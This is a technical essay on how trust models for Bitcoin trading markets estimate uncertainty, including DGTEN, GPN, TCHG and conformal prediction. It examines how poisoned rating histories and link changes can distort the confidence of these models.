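A model might give two traders the same 50% chance of dealing honestly next time, even though one has no ratings and the other has 49 positive and 49 negative ones. A few more ratings would reveal a lot about the newcomer but hardly anything about the other trader, who is inconsistent. Uncertainty from missing information is called epistemic, and uncertainty that more information can't remove is called aleatoric. The 50% figure doesn't distinguish between them, although they call for different responses. An operator could learn more about the newcomer by allowing a few small trades, which would be pointless with the inconsistent trader.

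Uncertainty about a participant also differs from uncertainty about an edge prediction. About 94% of the ratings on Bitcoin-Alpha are positive, so a model with no data on a newcomer can still predict with 94% confidence that Ana will trust him, and it would be right about 94% of the time. Conversely, a model may have long histories for both Ana and Ben, but its prediction of whether she will trust him may still be uncertain because ratings between similar pairs have been both positive and negative.

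### Counting the ratings

The beta reputation system starts by treating every possible rate of honest dealing, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After $r$ positive and $s$ negative ratings, its estimate is a beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $s+1$, and the expected trust is

$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

Subjective logic, a system for reasoning with incomplete evidence, divides the same counts into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) gives the formula as

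$$(b, d, u) = \frac{(r,\; s,\; 2)}{r+s+2}.$$

The three parts add up to 1. The 2 represents the starting assumption, which counts as much as one positive and one negative rating.

In the market of five, Chloe has trust ratings from Ben and Dev and a distrust rating from Eli. Her belief is 2/5, her disbelief 1/5 and her uncertainty 2/5. Her expected trust is her belief plus half of her uncertainty, or 3/5. The half is the base rate, the probability of honest dealing before any evidence. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) lists the base rate as the fourth part of an opinion. In a market where nine in ten ratings are positive, a base rate of 0.9 would be more realistic. It would raise Chloe's expected trust to 0.76 without changing her uncertainty.

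*Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (2020) calls a lack of evidence vacuity and contrasts it with dissonance, which measures conflict within the evidence. With only two labels, the usual formula for dissonance reduces to twice the smaller of belief and disbelief.

| Ratings received | Expected trust | Uncertainty (vacuity) | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
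| 2 positive, 1 negative (Chloe) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20 positive, 10 negative | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 49 positive, 49 negative | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The first and last rows have the same expected trust but opposite kinds of uncertainty. Dissonance can be high only when vacuity is low, since ratings have to exist before they can conflict.

Ratings can conflict for several reasons, and dissonance doesn't distinguish between them. The trader with 49 ratings of each kind may behave inconsistently, cheating half of its customers. A consistent trader could receive the same ratings if customers disagree about what counts as a late delivery, or if half of the ratings are false.

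### Uncertainty along a chain

The counts describe how the whole market sees Chloe. Subjective logic can also describe how Ana sees her, by discounting what Ben reports according to Ana's opinion of Ben. If Ana's opinion of Ben is $(b_1, d_1, u_1)$ and Ben's opinion of Chloe is $(b_2, d_2, u_2)$, the standard rule gives Ana the opinion

$$b = b_1 b_2, \qquad d = b_1 d_2, \qquad u = 1 - b_1(b_2 + d_2).$$

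Ana has given Ben a single trust rating, so her opinion of him is (1/3, 0, 2/3). Ben's opinion of Chloe is the same. Discounting gives Ana an opinion of Chloe of (1/9, 0, 8/9), so the uncertainty rises from 0.67 to 0.89 over one extra step. *PaTAS* (2025), which uses subjective logic to follow trust through neural networks, describes the purpose of discounting as making evidence from a partly reliable source weaker and more uncertain.

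Ana has a second chain to Chloe, through Dev, which gives the same result. If the two chains are independent, their evidence adds up and the combined uncertainty falls to 0.80. If Dev only repeats what Ben told him, the second chain adds no evidence, so the two opinions should be averaged, which leaves the uncertainty at 0.89. *PaTAS* notes that how to combine opinions depends on whether the sources are correlated. A trust graph doesn't usually contain this information, because a rating doesn't show how the rater formed an opinion.

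Usman and Lee object that the fixed rules of subjective logic generalise poorly where trust doesn't pass neatly along chains. DGTEN therefore learns how to combine messages, but it still combines spreads by a fixed rule.

### Gaussian message passing in DGTEN

DGTEN describes each participant with two lists of numbers, a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The mean serves as an ordinary embedding, and the spread contains a standard deviation for each number in the mean. Together they define a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) for each number.

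To get the starting values, DGTEN passes a participant's features through a learned linear layer and takes cosines and sines of the result. Two more linear layers then produce the mean and a list $s$, from which the model calculates the spread $\sigma$. In the paper's earlier version, $s$ is the logarithm of the variance and $\sigma = e^{s/2}$, which is always positive. The current version's formula is equivalent to $\sigma = \sqrt{s}$, which is probably a mistake because it has no real value when $s$ is negative. A small minimum keeps the starting spreads above zero.

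DGTEN also gives each rating a mean and a spread, which it recalculates from the rating's label in every round of message passing. Where the only labels are trust and distrust, all trust ratings have the same spread within a round, whoever gave them.

In each round, participant $i$ takes a weighted sum over the people who rated them:

$$\mu_{in} = \sum_j \alpha_{i \leftarrow j}\,\mu_j, \qquad \sigma_{in} = \sum_j |\alpha_{i \leftarrow j}|\,\sigma_j.$$

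The weights $\alpha$ come from RAECA, the similarity defence, or from a plain average if RAECA is off. DGTEN makes three more sums of this kind, for the ratings that $i$ received, the people whom $i$ rated and the ratings that $i$ gave. It joins the four means into $\mu_c$ and the four spreads into $\sigma_c$, and passes both through a linear layer:

$$\mu' = W\mu_c + b, \qquad \sigma' = |W|\,\sigma_c,$$

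where $|W|$ contains the same learned weights without their minus signs. If two inputs have spreads of 0.3 and 0.1 and weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the new spread is $0.5 \cdot 0.3 + 0.5 \cdot 0.1 = 0.2$. The minus sign can make the means cancel, but the spreads still add.

Finally, ReLU sets negative means and their spreads to 0. After three rounds, each participant has a list of spreads (32 in the published analysis). Usman and Lee average these into one node uncertainty score.

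### Why more raters don't reduce the spread

Suppose Chloe has two raters with equal weight and spreads of 0.2 and 0.4. DGTEN gives

$$0.5 \cdot 0.2 + 0.5 \cdot 0.4 = 0.30.$$

If the raters' errors were independent, they would sometimes cancel, and the correct standard deviation would be

$$\sqrt{(0.5 \cdot 0.2)^2 + (0.5 \cdot 0.4)^2} = 0.22.$$

Usman and Lee justify DGTEN's rule by noting that multiplying a quantity by $a$ multiplies its standard deviation by $|a|$. This is true of a single quantity, but the standard deviation of a sum equals the sum of its terms' standard deviations only when the errors are perfectly correlated. DGTEN's rule therefore gives the largest standard deviation the sum could have. This is a defensible precaution, particularly if one person may control several accounts.

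However, the spread hardly reflects how much evidence there is. The weights on a participant's raters add up to 1, so if every rater has a spread of 0.3, the weighted average is also 0.3, whether there are one, ten or a hundred raters. If the raters' errors were independent, the spread would fall to 0.09 with ten raters and 0.03 with a hundred. In the beta system, by contrast, increasing Chloe's ratings from 2 positive and 1 negative to 20 positive and 10 negative lowers the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.08.

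The ratings' own spreads also contribute an amount that depends on the share of distrust ratings, not on the total number of ratings. If trust ratings have a spread of 0.1 and distrust ratings have a spread of 0.3, Chloe's average spread is 0.17 whether she has three ratings or thirty in the same proportion.

The model doesn't directly count disagreement between raters either. Two raters with means of 0.9 and 0.1 and spreads of 0.2 give an average spread of 0.2, the same as if both means were 0.5. If the model treated their estimates as two competing guesses about Chloe, the disagreement would raise the standard deviation to 0.45.

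A participant who has received no ratings may even get a lower uncertainty than Chloe. Nobody has rated Eli, so his sum over received ratings is empty, and its mean and spread are both 0 unless the code fills in a default value. Suppose each of Chloe's four joined spreads is 0.3 and the linear layer gives each a weight of 0.5, for a new spread of 0.6. If both of Eli's trustee parts are 0 and his trustor parts match Chloe's, his new spread is only 0.3. A self-loop would include Eli's own embedding in the average over his raters, which would fill one of the two empty parts but not the other. By contrast, the beta system gives a participant with no ratings the maximum uncertainty.

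The number of ratings can still affect the spread indirectly. If the starting features come from node2vec, busy traders may start with different spreads from newcomers. The weights in the linear layers also don't have to add up to 1. But none of these steps makes the spread fall as evidence accumulates.

It's also unclear whether the weights always add up to 1 when a participant acts as a trustor. From the notation, DGTEN seems to reuse the weight that each recipient gives the participant's rating. If so, a participant whose ratings carry a lot of weight with many recipients would have a large total weight and a large spread. A plain average over the people they rated would avoid this.

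### What ReLU does to the spread

DGTEN sets the standard deviation to 0 whenever the mean is negative, which can discard substantial uncertainty. For example, if the value follows a bell curve with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it has a 42% chance of being positive, in which case ReLU would leave it unchanged. The standard deviation after ReLU should therefore be about 0.26, not 0.

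If the mean moves slightly, to 0.1, the correct standard deviation is about 0.33, but DGTEN records 0.5. This small change moves DGTEN's spread from one extreme to the other, while the real uncertainty barely changes.

These zeros also count toward the participant's overall uncertainty score, which is the average spread across all features. If 20 of a participant's 32 features are active, each with a spread of 0.3, the score is 0.19. If only eight are active with the same spread, it is 0.08. The score therefore depends partly on how many features are active, which has no obvious connection with how much evidence the model has about the participant. In the next round, the zeros are passed to neighbours and lower their spreads.

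### Does anything train the spread?

In DGTEN's current equations, only the means from each snapshot enter the temporal layers. Both parts of the training error (the prediction error and the penalty on the smooth curve) depend only on those layers' output.

The spreads have no other route to the predictions. RAECA compares means, and the formula for a new mean uses only other means. If $W_\sigma$ stands for the weights that produce the starting spreads and $\mathcal{L}$ for the training error, then

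$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_\sigma} = 0.$$

Changing $W_\sigma$ doesn't change the error, so the error's gradient with respect to $W_\sigma$ is zero. These weights would keep their random starting values, or shrink a little if the software applies weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The same is true of the weights that give each rating label its spread.

This interpretation is based on the equations, and the code may differ. In one sentence of the earlier version, Usman and Lee describe both the means and the spreads as input to the temporal layer. But in the same version they list as a limitation that node uncertainty isn't yet fully part of prediction, and in the current version they call uncertainty a "structural diagnostic". They don't appear to have released code that would show which description is right.

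An untrained spread could still carry some information. The weights in $W$ are trained, because the means use them too, and multiplying the starting spreads by $|W|$ shows roughly how far an embedding could move if its inputs were off by those amounts. This measure of sensitivity could help find fragile embeddings, but it doesn't measure how much evidence the model has, and nothing makes it match the size of the model's actual errors. It would need to match them to be the "calibrated confidence" that the abstract describes.

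On Bitcoin-Alpha, DGTEN's MCC for newcomers is 0.480, compared with 0.384 for TrustGuard. Usman and Lee credited their uncertainty modelling for the lead in the earlier version. If the spreads don't reach the predictions, the improvement must come from other parts of the model, such as the cosine and sine features or the temporal layers.

There are established ways to give a spread a training signal. A model can draw random values from each bell curve and make its predictions from those, so a badly chosen spread makes the predictions worse. The earlier version explains that DGTEN skips this sampling to keep the computation simple. Another way, for a model that predicts a number, is to minimise

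$$\log \sigma + \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $e$ is the prediction error. A spread that is too small makes the second term large, and one that is too large increases the first. If the error is always 0.4 in size, the best spread is exactly 0.4.

### Networks that learn how much evidence they have

Evidential graph networks output a learned amount of evidence for each label, similar to the counts $r$ and $s$. They represent this evidence with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two labels. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes training such a network with a squared error, an estimate of the evidence from the graph, and a teacher network that refines the predicted probabilities.

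The usual squared error for a Dirichlet distribution is

$$\sum_k (y_k - \bar p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\bar p_k (1 - \bar p_k)}{S + 1},$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, $\bar p_k$ is the predicted probability of label $k$, and $S$ is the total evidence, including the starting counts. Unlike the spread in DGTEN, $S$ appears in the training error, so the network learns to adjust it.

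On its own, though, this formula lets a network lower its error by overstating its evidence. With two labels and a probability of 0.8 for the correct one, the error is 0.133 when $S$ is 5 and 0.086 when $S$ is 50. A larger $S$ lowers the error even when the prediction is wrong. The estimate from the graph works against this. It assigns evidence to each node according to its distance from nodes with known labels, and the network is penalized for departing from it. A node far from every labelled example should therefore end up with little evidence.

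Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, criticise this combination of parts because it can't easily separate what a node's own features contribute from what its neighbours contribute. Their model, GPN, handles the two in separate steps. It first uses only the node's features to estimate how common such features are within each class in the training data. Common features produce high pseudo-counts, which are learned equivalents of $r$ and $s$, and unusual features produce low ones.

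GPN then spreads the pseudo-counts through the graph with personalised PageRank, which gives more weight to nodes that a random walk from the starting node visits often. Finally, it adds an initial count of 1 to each class.

Suppose Chloe has pseudo-counts of (2, 0) for the classes trustworthy and untrustworthy, Ben has (8, 0) and Dev has (0, 4). PageRank gives Chloe's counts half of the weight and the other two a quarter each, so the weighted counts sum to (3, 1). Adding the starting count of 1 for each class gives (4, 2). Chloe's estimated chance of being trustworthy is 4/6, or 67%, and the subjective-logic formula gives an uncertainty of 2/6, or 0.33. If Dev's counts were (4, 0) instead, her chance would rise to 83%, but the uncertainty would stay at 0.33 because the total evidence is the same. Conflict between neighbours therefore changes the aleatoric uncertainty but not the epistemic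 uncertainty.

GPN's training error depends on the whole Dirichlet distribution, including the total count, and includes a reward for distributions that stay spread out, which discourages the network from overestimating the evidence. Stadler and colleagues report that GPN estimates uncertainty better than existing methods in tests that included finding nodes with abnormal features and nodes from classes left out of training.

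The PageRank weights in GPN also add up to 1, so a node with more neighbours doesn't automatically get more evidence. The total evidence depends on how familiar the features of the node and its neighbours are. This suits a citation network, where each paper has its own text to judge, but it suits a market less well if the main question is how many people have dealt with a trader.

### From nodes to ratings

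GPN would need substantial changes before it could process trust ratings. It requires node features that don't depend on the graph, and the Bitcoin records have none. It also treats a link as a sign of similarity. If Ben is trustworthy and distrusts Chloe, the link between them would pass his "trustworthy" counts on to her, even though his rating is evidence that she is untrustworthy. Finally, GPN estimates uncertainty for each node, but an operator may also want an estimate for each directed pair.

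*Deep Learning for Predicting Dynamic Uncertain Opinions in Network Data* (2019) is a closer match. It uses a graph network and a gated recurrent unit to predict unknown subjective-logic opinions from observed ones. Each observed opinion includes an uncertainty value, which gives the model a training target that DGTEN lacks. But these values are calculated from counts of evidence, so the model's uncertainty estimates depend on the assumptions behind those counts.

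In the Bitcoin records, each person rates another at most once, so this method would make every observed opinion either (1/3, 0, 2/3) or (0, 1/3, 2/3). The uncertainty would always be 2/3, and a model could match it perfectly without learning anything about who is well known.

A designer could train the model on participants instead of pairs. The model would read a participant's history up to some date and output the two parameters of a beta distribution. Training would then score that distribution on how many of the participant's later ratings were positive. Distributions that were needlessly wide, or narrow and in the wrong place, would score badly. This would train the uncertainty estimate on data the Bitcoin sites already have. Participants with only one later rating would contribute almost nothing to that training, because a single outcome tests the expected trust and not the distribution's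 width.

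## Do the uncertainty estimates stay reliable when the history is poisoned?

A poisoned history can make a model more confident as well as less accurate, because false ratings look like extra evidence. Published results for trust models don't show how often this happens. Usman and Lee measured DGTEN's node uncertainty only when there was no attack, and Liao and colleagues reported TCHG's calibration only for clean data. Experiments on other graph networks show that an attacker can distort a model's confidence without changing its predicted labels.

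### False ratings count as evidence

For example, a trader who deals honestly about three times in four might have three positive ratings and one negative. The count formulas give an expected trust of 0.67 and an uncertainty of 0.33. If attackers add four fake negative ratings, the uncertainty falls to 0.20 even though the expected trust, now 0.40, is further from the trader's true rate of honest dealing.

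Dissonance, the measure of conflict within the evidence, gives some warning here, but not in every attack.

| Ratings on the record | Expected trust | Uncertainty | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 positive, 1 negative, all honest | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus 4 false negatives | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus 40 false negatives | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| No honest ratings, 4 false positives | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

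Four false negative ratings nearly double the dissonance, but 40 outnumber the honest ratings so heavily that the dissonance falls below its original level. The last row describes a dishonest newcomer with four accomplices. No honest rating contradicts the accomplices' ratings, so the newcomer's record looks short but consistent.

DGTEN averages raters' spreads instead of counting ratings, so an attack's effect on the uncertainty estimate depends on the attackers' own spreads. If Chloe has two honest raters with spreads of 0.4, and four attackers with spreads of 0.1 also rate her, the plain average over her raters falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Attackers with spreads above 0.4 would raise it.

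### What DGTEN's measurements cover

Usman and Lee examined the spreads on Bitcoin-OTC, divided into ten snapshots. To examine one period closely, they trained DGTEN on the first nine snapshots, ranked participants by their largest single spread and grouped the top 20 by the pattern across their 32 features. To follow uncertainty over time, they compared each participant's average spread in each snapshot with a threshold of 0.4. These averages were above the threshold 7,542 times and below it 39,506 times.

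Usman and Lee propose using the estimates to decide how much to automate. The system would handle low-uncertainty participants automatically, send those in the middle for verification, and make no automatic trust decisions about the most uncertain. Three groups require two thresholds, but the analysis uses only one, which they describe as a policy choice rather than something the model learns. If nothing trains the spreads, as the equations suggest, their scale depends partly on random starting values, so a threshold of 0.4 could flag a different share of participants after each training run.

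The two counts add up to 47,048, which is exactly eight times 5,881, the number of participants in the whole record. Eight snapshots remain after the first two, which served as the initial training window. The analysis therefore seems to include every participant in each of these eight snapshots, even people who hadn't yet joined or had no ratings in that period. If such people get a spread of 0, as the published equations suggest, many of the 39,506 "stable" cases may be absent people.

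Giving absent people an uncertainty of 0 also affects the paper's suggestion that spikes in the number of uncertain participants, which occurred in snapshots 3 to 7, could indicate a compromise. The count above the threshold will tend to rise whenever more people trade, with or without an attack. Dividing it by the number of active participants would remove this effect.

Usman and Lee didn't test the suggestion against known attacks. They measured uncertainty only with RAECA, DGTEN's similarity filter, switched off, and they report no calibration score. The spreads are calculated using RAECA's weights, so the measured values come from a different configuration than the defended model in the attack experiments. They attribute some of DGTEN's resilience on Bitcoin-Alpha to better uncertainty estimation, but they present uncertainty measurements only for Bitcoin-OTC.

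A simple way to test the alarm is to inject one of the simulated attacks into a single snapshot, calculate the spreads with and without the attack, and check whether the victims' uncertainty rises. Researchers already know who the victims are because their own code selects them.

### Three ways to test an uncertainty estimate

Suppose a model has learned from a record in which attackers targeted Chloe and Finn. It now predicts how six traders will be rated.

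| Trader | Attacked | Confidence in the prediction | Node uncertainty | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | 0.9 | 0.2 | right |
| Ben | no | 0.9 | 0.3 | right |
| Dev | no | 0.9 | 0.4 | right |
| Eli | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | right |
| Chloe | yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | wrong |
| Finn | yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | wrong |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps:

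$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share it got right and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is its average confidence. The model is right about three of the four traders at 0.9, a gap of 0.15, and one of the two at 0.6, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.13.

For a trust model, ECE would show whether predictions made with 90% confidence are still right about 90% of the time after an attack. But it can miss damage confined to the victims. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with 90% confidence and is right on 50% of the 100 that concern victims and 94% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 89.6%, so its ECE is 0.004. Researchers would need to calculate ECE separately for victims to detect the damage. A model could also achieve a near-zero ECE without distinguishing between users,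 by giving everyone the market's average chance of a trust rating.

Detection means using uncertainty to separate attacked participants from the rest. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen victim has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen non-victim. Chloe's uncertainty of 0.1 is lower than that of all four non-victims, and Finn's 0.5 is higher than that of three of them. Three of the eight pairs are therefore ordered correctly, which gives a score of 0.375, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A model that bases uncertainty on the number of ratings could easily score below 0.5, because an attack adds ratings to its victims' records and so lowers their uncertainty.

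The third test lets the model abstain on its most uncertain cases and measures the error rate on the rest. The model is wrong about two of the six traders, or 33%. If it abstains on Eli and Finn, it is wrong about one of the remaining four, or 25%. Abstaining helps a little in this example, even though uncertainty is a poor detector of victims. The model still decides automatically on Chloe, the more dangerous case, because its uncertainty about her is the lowest.

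### How TCHG's calibration could fail

Unlike DGTEN, TCHG trains its uncertainty score. For a pair with predicted trust probability $p$, label $y$ (1 for a recorded trust link, 0 for a random unlinked pair) and uncertainty $u$, its training error includes

$$(u - |p - y|)^2.$$

This pushes the uncertainty towards the size of the model's error. After training, TCHG also rescales its probabilities using two numbers fitted on a validation set, which is data held out from training.

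Liao and colleagues report an ECE of 0.016 on Epinions, compared with 0.265 without the final rescaling. Training without the uncertainty terms barely changed the ECE (0.019) but more than doubled the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, from 0.027 to 0.061. When TCHG abstained on the most uncertain half of the candidate pairs, its mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.717 to 0.970 for observed users and from 0.477 to 0.753 for newcomers.

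The abstention result needs a control. Candidate pairs include the random pairs that compete with each true link, so abstaining may shorten the list in which the true link is ranked. A true link in third place scores 0.33. If each of the two pairs ranked above it were removed at random with 50% probability, it would score 0.58 on average, even without the uncertainty estimates. Abstaining on a random half of the pairs would show how much of the gain comes from shorter lists.

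The ECE applies to a test set with equal numbers of trust links and random pairs. On the whole site, about 0.4% of possible directed pairs are trust links. A probability of 0.8 that is accurate for the balanced set therefore corresponds to about 1.5% for a pair drawn at random from the site. An operator would have to correct for this even if nobody attacked the record.

Liao and colleagues did not measure calibration or abstention on poisoned data, and their poisoning experiments report only ranking scores. TCHG's design suggests that poisoning could make its uncertainty estimates misleading, because training pushes uncertainty towards the gap between the predicted probability and the label, even when the label is false. Suppose the training data contain a false trust link to a dishonest account. If the model gives the link a probability of 0.9, training pushes its uncertainty towards 0.1.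 If it gives the link a more accurate probability of 0.2, training pushes its uncertainty towards 0.8.

TCHG also estimates a memory's uncertainty solely from the time since its last update. With the model's setting for context memory, the uncertainty is 0.11 after one unit of time and 0.70 after ten. The model gives less weight to uncertain memories, so a recent false event can lower a stale memory's uncertainty and increase its weight.

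The rescaling step is only as reliable as the validation set. Suppose a model on a site with distrust ratings gives 100 validation pairs a 0.9 chance of trust, and 90 of them are trust ratings. If attackers add 50 false distrust ratings between pairs that the model also scores at 0.9, the share of trust falls to 90 out of 150, and rescaling lowers the probability to 0.6. A test set with the same proportion of false ratings would show almost no calibration error, although an honest rating would still have a 0.9 chance of being trust. ECE should therefore be measured on ratings that the attackers could not have added or changed.

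### What changed links do to confidence

Stadler and colleagues tested GPN by changing a fraction of the links at random. Aleatoric uncertainty rose for every model they tested, but GPN's average epistemic uncertainty (the part due to missing evidence) stayed constant. They consider this reasonable because random changes leave the average amount of evidence around a node the same. An operator's alarm based on epistemic uncertainty might therefore not go off when links are corrupted.

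A constant average can also hide changes for individual nodes, and an attacker can choose links deliberately rather than at random. Suppose Chloe and her only neighbour each have learned evidence worth two observations, and PageRank gives each half of the weight. Adding the starting count of two brings her total to 4, so the subjective-logic formula gives an uncertainty of 0.50. An attacker whose features are very common in the training data might have evidence worth 20 observations. If the attacker links to her and takes half of the neighbour's weight, her total rises to 8.5 and her uncertainty falls to 0.24. This example follows from GPN's arithmetic, but the random changes don't test it.

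Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, designed an attack on calibration. It changes a node's links to make the model overconfident or underconfident without changing the predicted label, so an operator who monitors accuracy would see nothing wrong. In their fraud example, a fraudster links to trusted accounts to make the model more certain of a mistaken "legitimate" label. Alternatively, the fraudster links to a mixture of accounts, which lowers the fraud score from 99% to 60% and sends the case to slow manual review.

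The attack uses gradients to find influential links, and it lowers confidence by pushing all the label probabilities towards equality. Because it has to keep the label unchanged, it gives lower priority to links that seem likely to flip it. If the label flips anyway, the attack switches to restoring the original label. It also follows several promising sequences of changes at once, because the best first change doesn't always lead to the best final result.

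In one test, all 100 attacks designed to lower confidence succeeded, reducing it by 0.36. A standard gradient attack adapted to the same aim succeeded in 76 cases and reduced confidence by 0.29. Random changes to the target's links reduced it by 0.24, about two-thirds as much as the first attack, so an attacker can apparently do much of the harm without calculating which links to change.

The attacks often changed ECE substantially. One model tested on Cora, a citation network, used temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence levels with one fitted number, much like TCHG's final step. Its ECE rose from 0.045 without an attack to 0.089 under the attack that lowers confidence and 0.070 under the one that raises it.

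The attack that raises confidence had mixed results, although Dang and colleagues describe it as consistently effective. It increased the ECE in 13 of 20 combinations of dataset and calibration method, left it unchanged in one and reduced it in six, possibly because some models were underconfident before the attack and raising their confidence brought it closer to their real accuracy.

In a model with two labels, such as trust and distrust, lowering confidence can hurt calibration more than raising it. If the model is right 90% of the time and an attacker pushes its confidence down to 50%, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40. If the attacker pushes confidence up to 100%, the ECE is 0.10. The theorem in *The Confidence Trap* also gives 0.40 for the first case, but it gives 0.50 for the second regardless of the model's accuracy, which doesn't fit the usual definition of ECE. Raising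 confidence may still do more harm to a market, because the model then labels some fraudsters as trusted with 100% confidence.

One calibration method, DCGC, had the lowest ECE under the full confidence-lowering attack on nearly all of the eight datasets. On PubMed, another citation network, its ECE was 0.065, while the other eight methods ranged from 0.120 to 0.162. DCGC gives informative links more weight, so this result is encouraging for trust models that already reweight ratings, though their weights serve a different purpose.

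These results are only indirect evidence about poisoned histories. They come from evasion attacks, in which the attackers changed links after the model was trained. The attackers also knew the model's gradients and could delete links as well as add them, and the model classified nodes rather than predicting ratings. The number of changes was realistic, however, because Dang and colleagues varied it from half to twice the average number of links per node, a range that includes the scale of the simulated attacks on TrustGuard and DGTEN.

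An attack during training is closer to poisoning. Dang and colleagues cite work on images in which such an attack made models' predictions much more certain without reducing their accuracy on ordinary data. They also cite evidence that Dirichlet-based models, the family to which GPN belongs, can give unreliable uncertainty estimates when someone perturbs the input.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

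Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels. The operator chooses an error rate $\alpha$, and the method guarantees that

$$\Pr[\,y \in C(x)\,] \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C(x)$ is the set for a new case $x$ and $y$ is its true label. In a trust model, the set could contain trust, distrust, both or neither.

To build the sets, the operator first trains a model and then applies it to separate calibration data with known labels. Each calibration rating gets a score, such as the probability the model assigned to its true label. With 19 calibration ratings and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the second-lowest score. If the lowest four scores are 0.15, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.60, the threshold is 0.30, and a new pair's set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A pair with probabilities of 0.75 for trust and 0.25 for distrust gets the set {trust}. A pair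 at 0.60 and 0.40 gets both labels, which shows the operator that the prediction is ambiguous.

The coverage guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases together with new ones would make no statistical difference. The guarantee holds on average across cases, not for each participant or label. On Bitcoin-OTC, a method that always answered {trust} would reach about 90% coverage while missing every distrust rating. Setting a separate threshold for each label would prevent this, but the distrust threshold would be based on much less calibration data.

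Attackers can raise or lower the threshold by adding ratings to the calibration data. If they add three false distrust ratings to which the model gave a probability of 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.05 and most prediction sets contain both labels. If they instead add 21 ratings with scores of 0.95, the threshold rises to 0.60, the fourth-lowest of the 40 scores. Only 16 of the original 19 ratings reach it, so coverage of honest ratings falls to about 84%.

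### The cost of protecting the sets

In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) protect both stages by dividing the data. They train a separate classifier on each part of the training data and base each label's score on how many classifiers vote for it. They then calculate a separate threshold from each part of the calibration data. Each threshold produces a prediction set, and a label enters the final set only if enough of these sets include it. A false data point can affect only one part, as in the partitioned voting described earlier for single predictions.

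With 22 calibration parts and 90% coverage, the formula requires a label to appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets. A label that appears in all 22 therefore survives four poisoned calibration points, but five could remove it. Adding a label that few sets include is harder, since one that appears in only two would need another 16.

The experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of images with ten labels. A set of labels counts as protected in the table if the attacker provably can't remove any of them.

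| Data the attacker can change | Coverage without an attack | Average set size | Poisoned points | Protected sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | 90.2% | 0.94 | 4 | over 93% |
| Training only | 90.7% | 3.18 | 4 | over 34% |
| Both | 92% | 3.41 | 3 in each | over 31% |

Protecting the calibration data barely enlarged the prediction sets. Protecting the training data enlarged them much more, because each of the 100 classifiers learned from only a small part of it. The sets then contained more than three of the ten labels on average, and only about a third were guaranteed not to lose a label. A trust model with two labels has less room for larger sets, because a set with both already contains every possible answer.

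The method guarantees 90% coverage only for clean data. Under attack, it guarantees that particular sets won't lose labels, not that 90% of sets will contain the correct label. Scholten and Günnemann note that most earlier work instead certified coverage when attackers poison the calibration data. One such method, also from 2024, handles changes to existing calibration points but not added or deleted ones, so it wouldn't apply to the false ratings in the simulated attacks.

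### Would the guarantee hold in a changing market?

The experiments by Scholten and Günnemann cover only images, and a trust graph breaks some of the assumptions behind their guarantee. An image in the calibration data affects no other image's score, whereas a false rating in a graph network can change the embeddings of everyone within three steps, and so change the scores of many calibration pairs. A guarantee that holds for up to four poisoned calibration points therefore does not necessarily hold for four false ratings, unless each model uses only its own part of the record.

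Coverage can fall over time even without attackers. Suppose 5% of the calibration ratings are distrust and the method outputs {trust} for everyone. Its coverage is then 95%, above a target of 90%. If distrust rises to 20% in the next snapshot, coverage drops to 80%. Calibrating on the most recent snapshot would reduce the mismatch, but it would also let attackers move the threshold by concentrating their false ratings there.

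It would be more promising to calibrate on trades that the operator has verified, for instance by holding the payment until both sides confirm delivery. Scholten and Günnemann point out that poisoned training data alone can't break the coverage guarantee while exchangeability holds, because the model is already fixed when calibration begins. On a poisoned history, the prediction sets would be less informative because more of them would contain both "trust" and "distrust", but their average coverage would stay on target.

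Calibrating on verified trades would work only if the operator chose them at random from the kind of trades it wants to predict, and nobody altered the record between calibration and prediction. A single threshold at 90% coverage needs at least nine verified trades. Separate thresholds for trust and distrust would take about 90 on Bitcoin-OTC, where only one rating in ten is distrust, and several hundred would give more stable results. Even then, the guarantee would hold only on average across the whole market. If 5% of the predictions concerned victims of an attack, the prediction sets for all of them could be wrong while overall coverage stayed at 90%.
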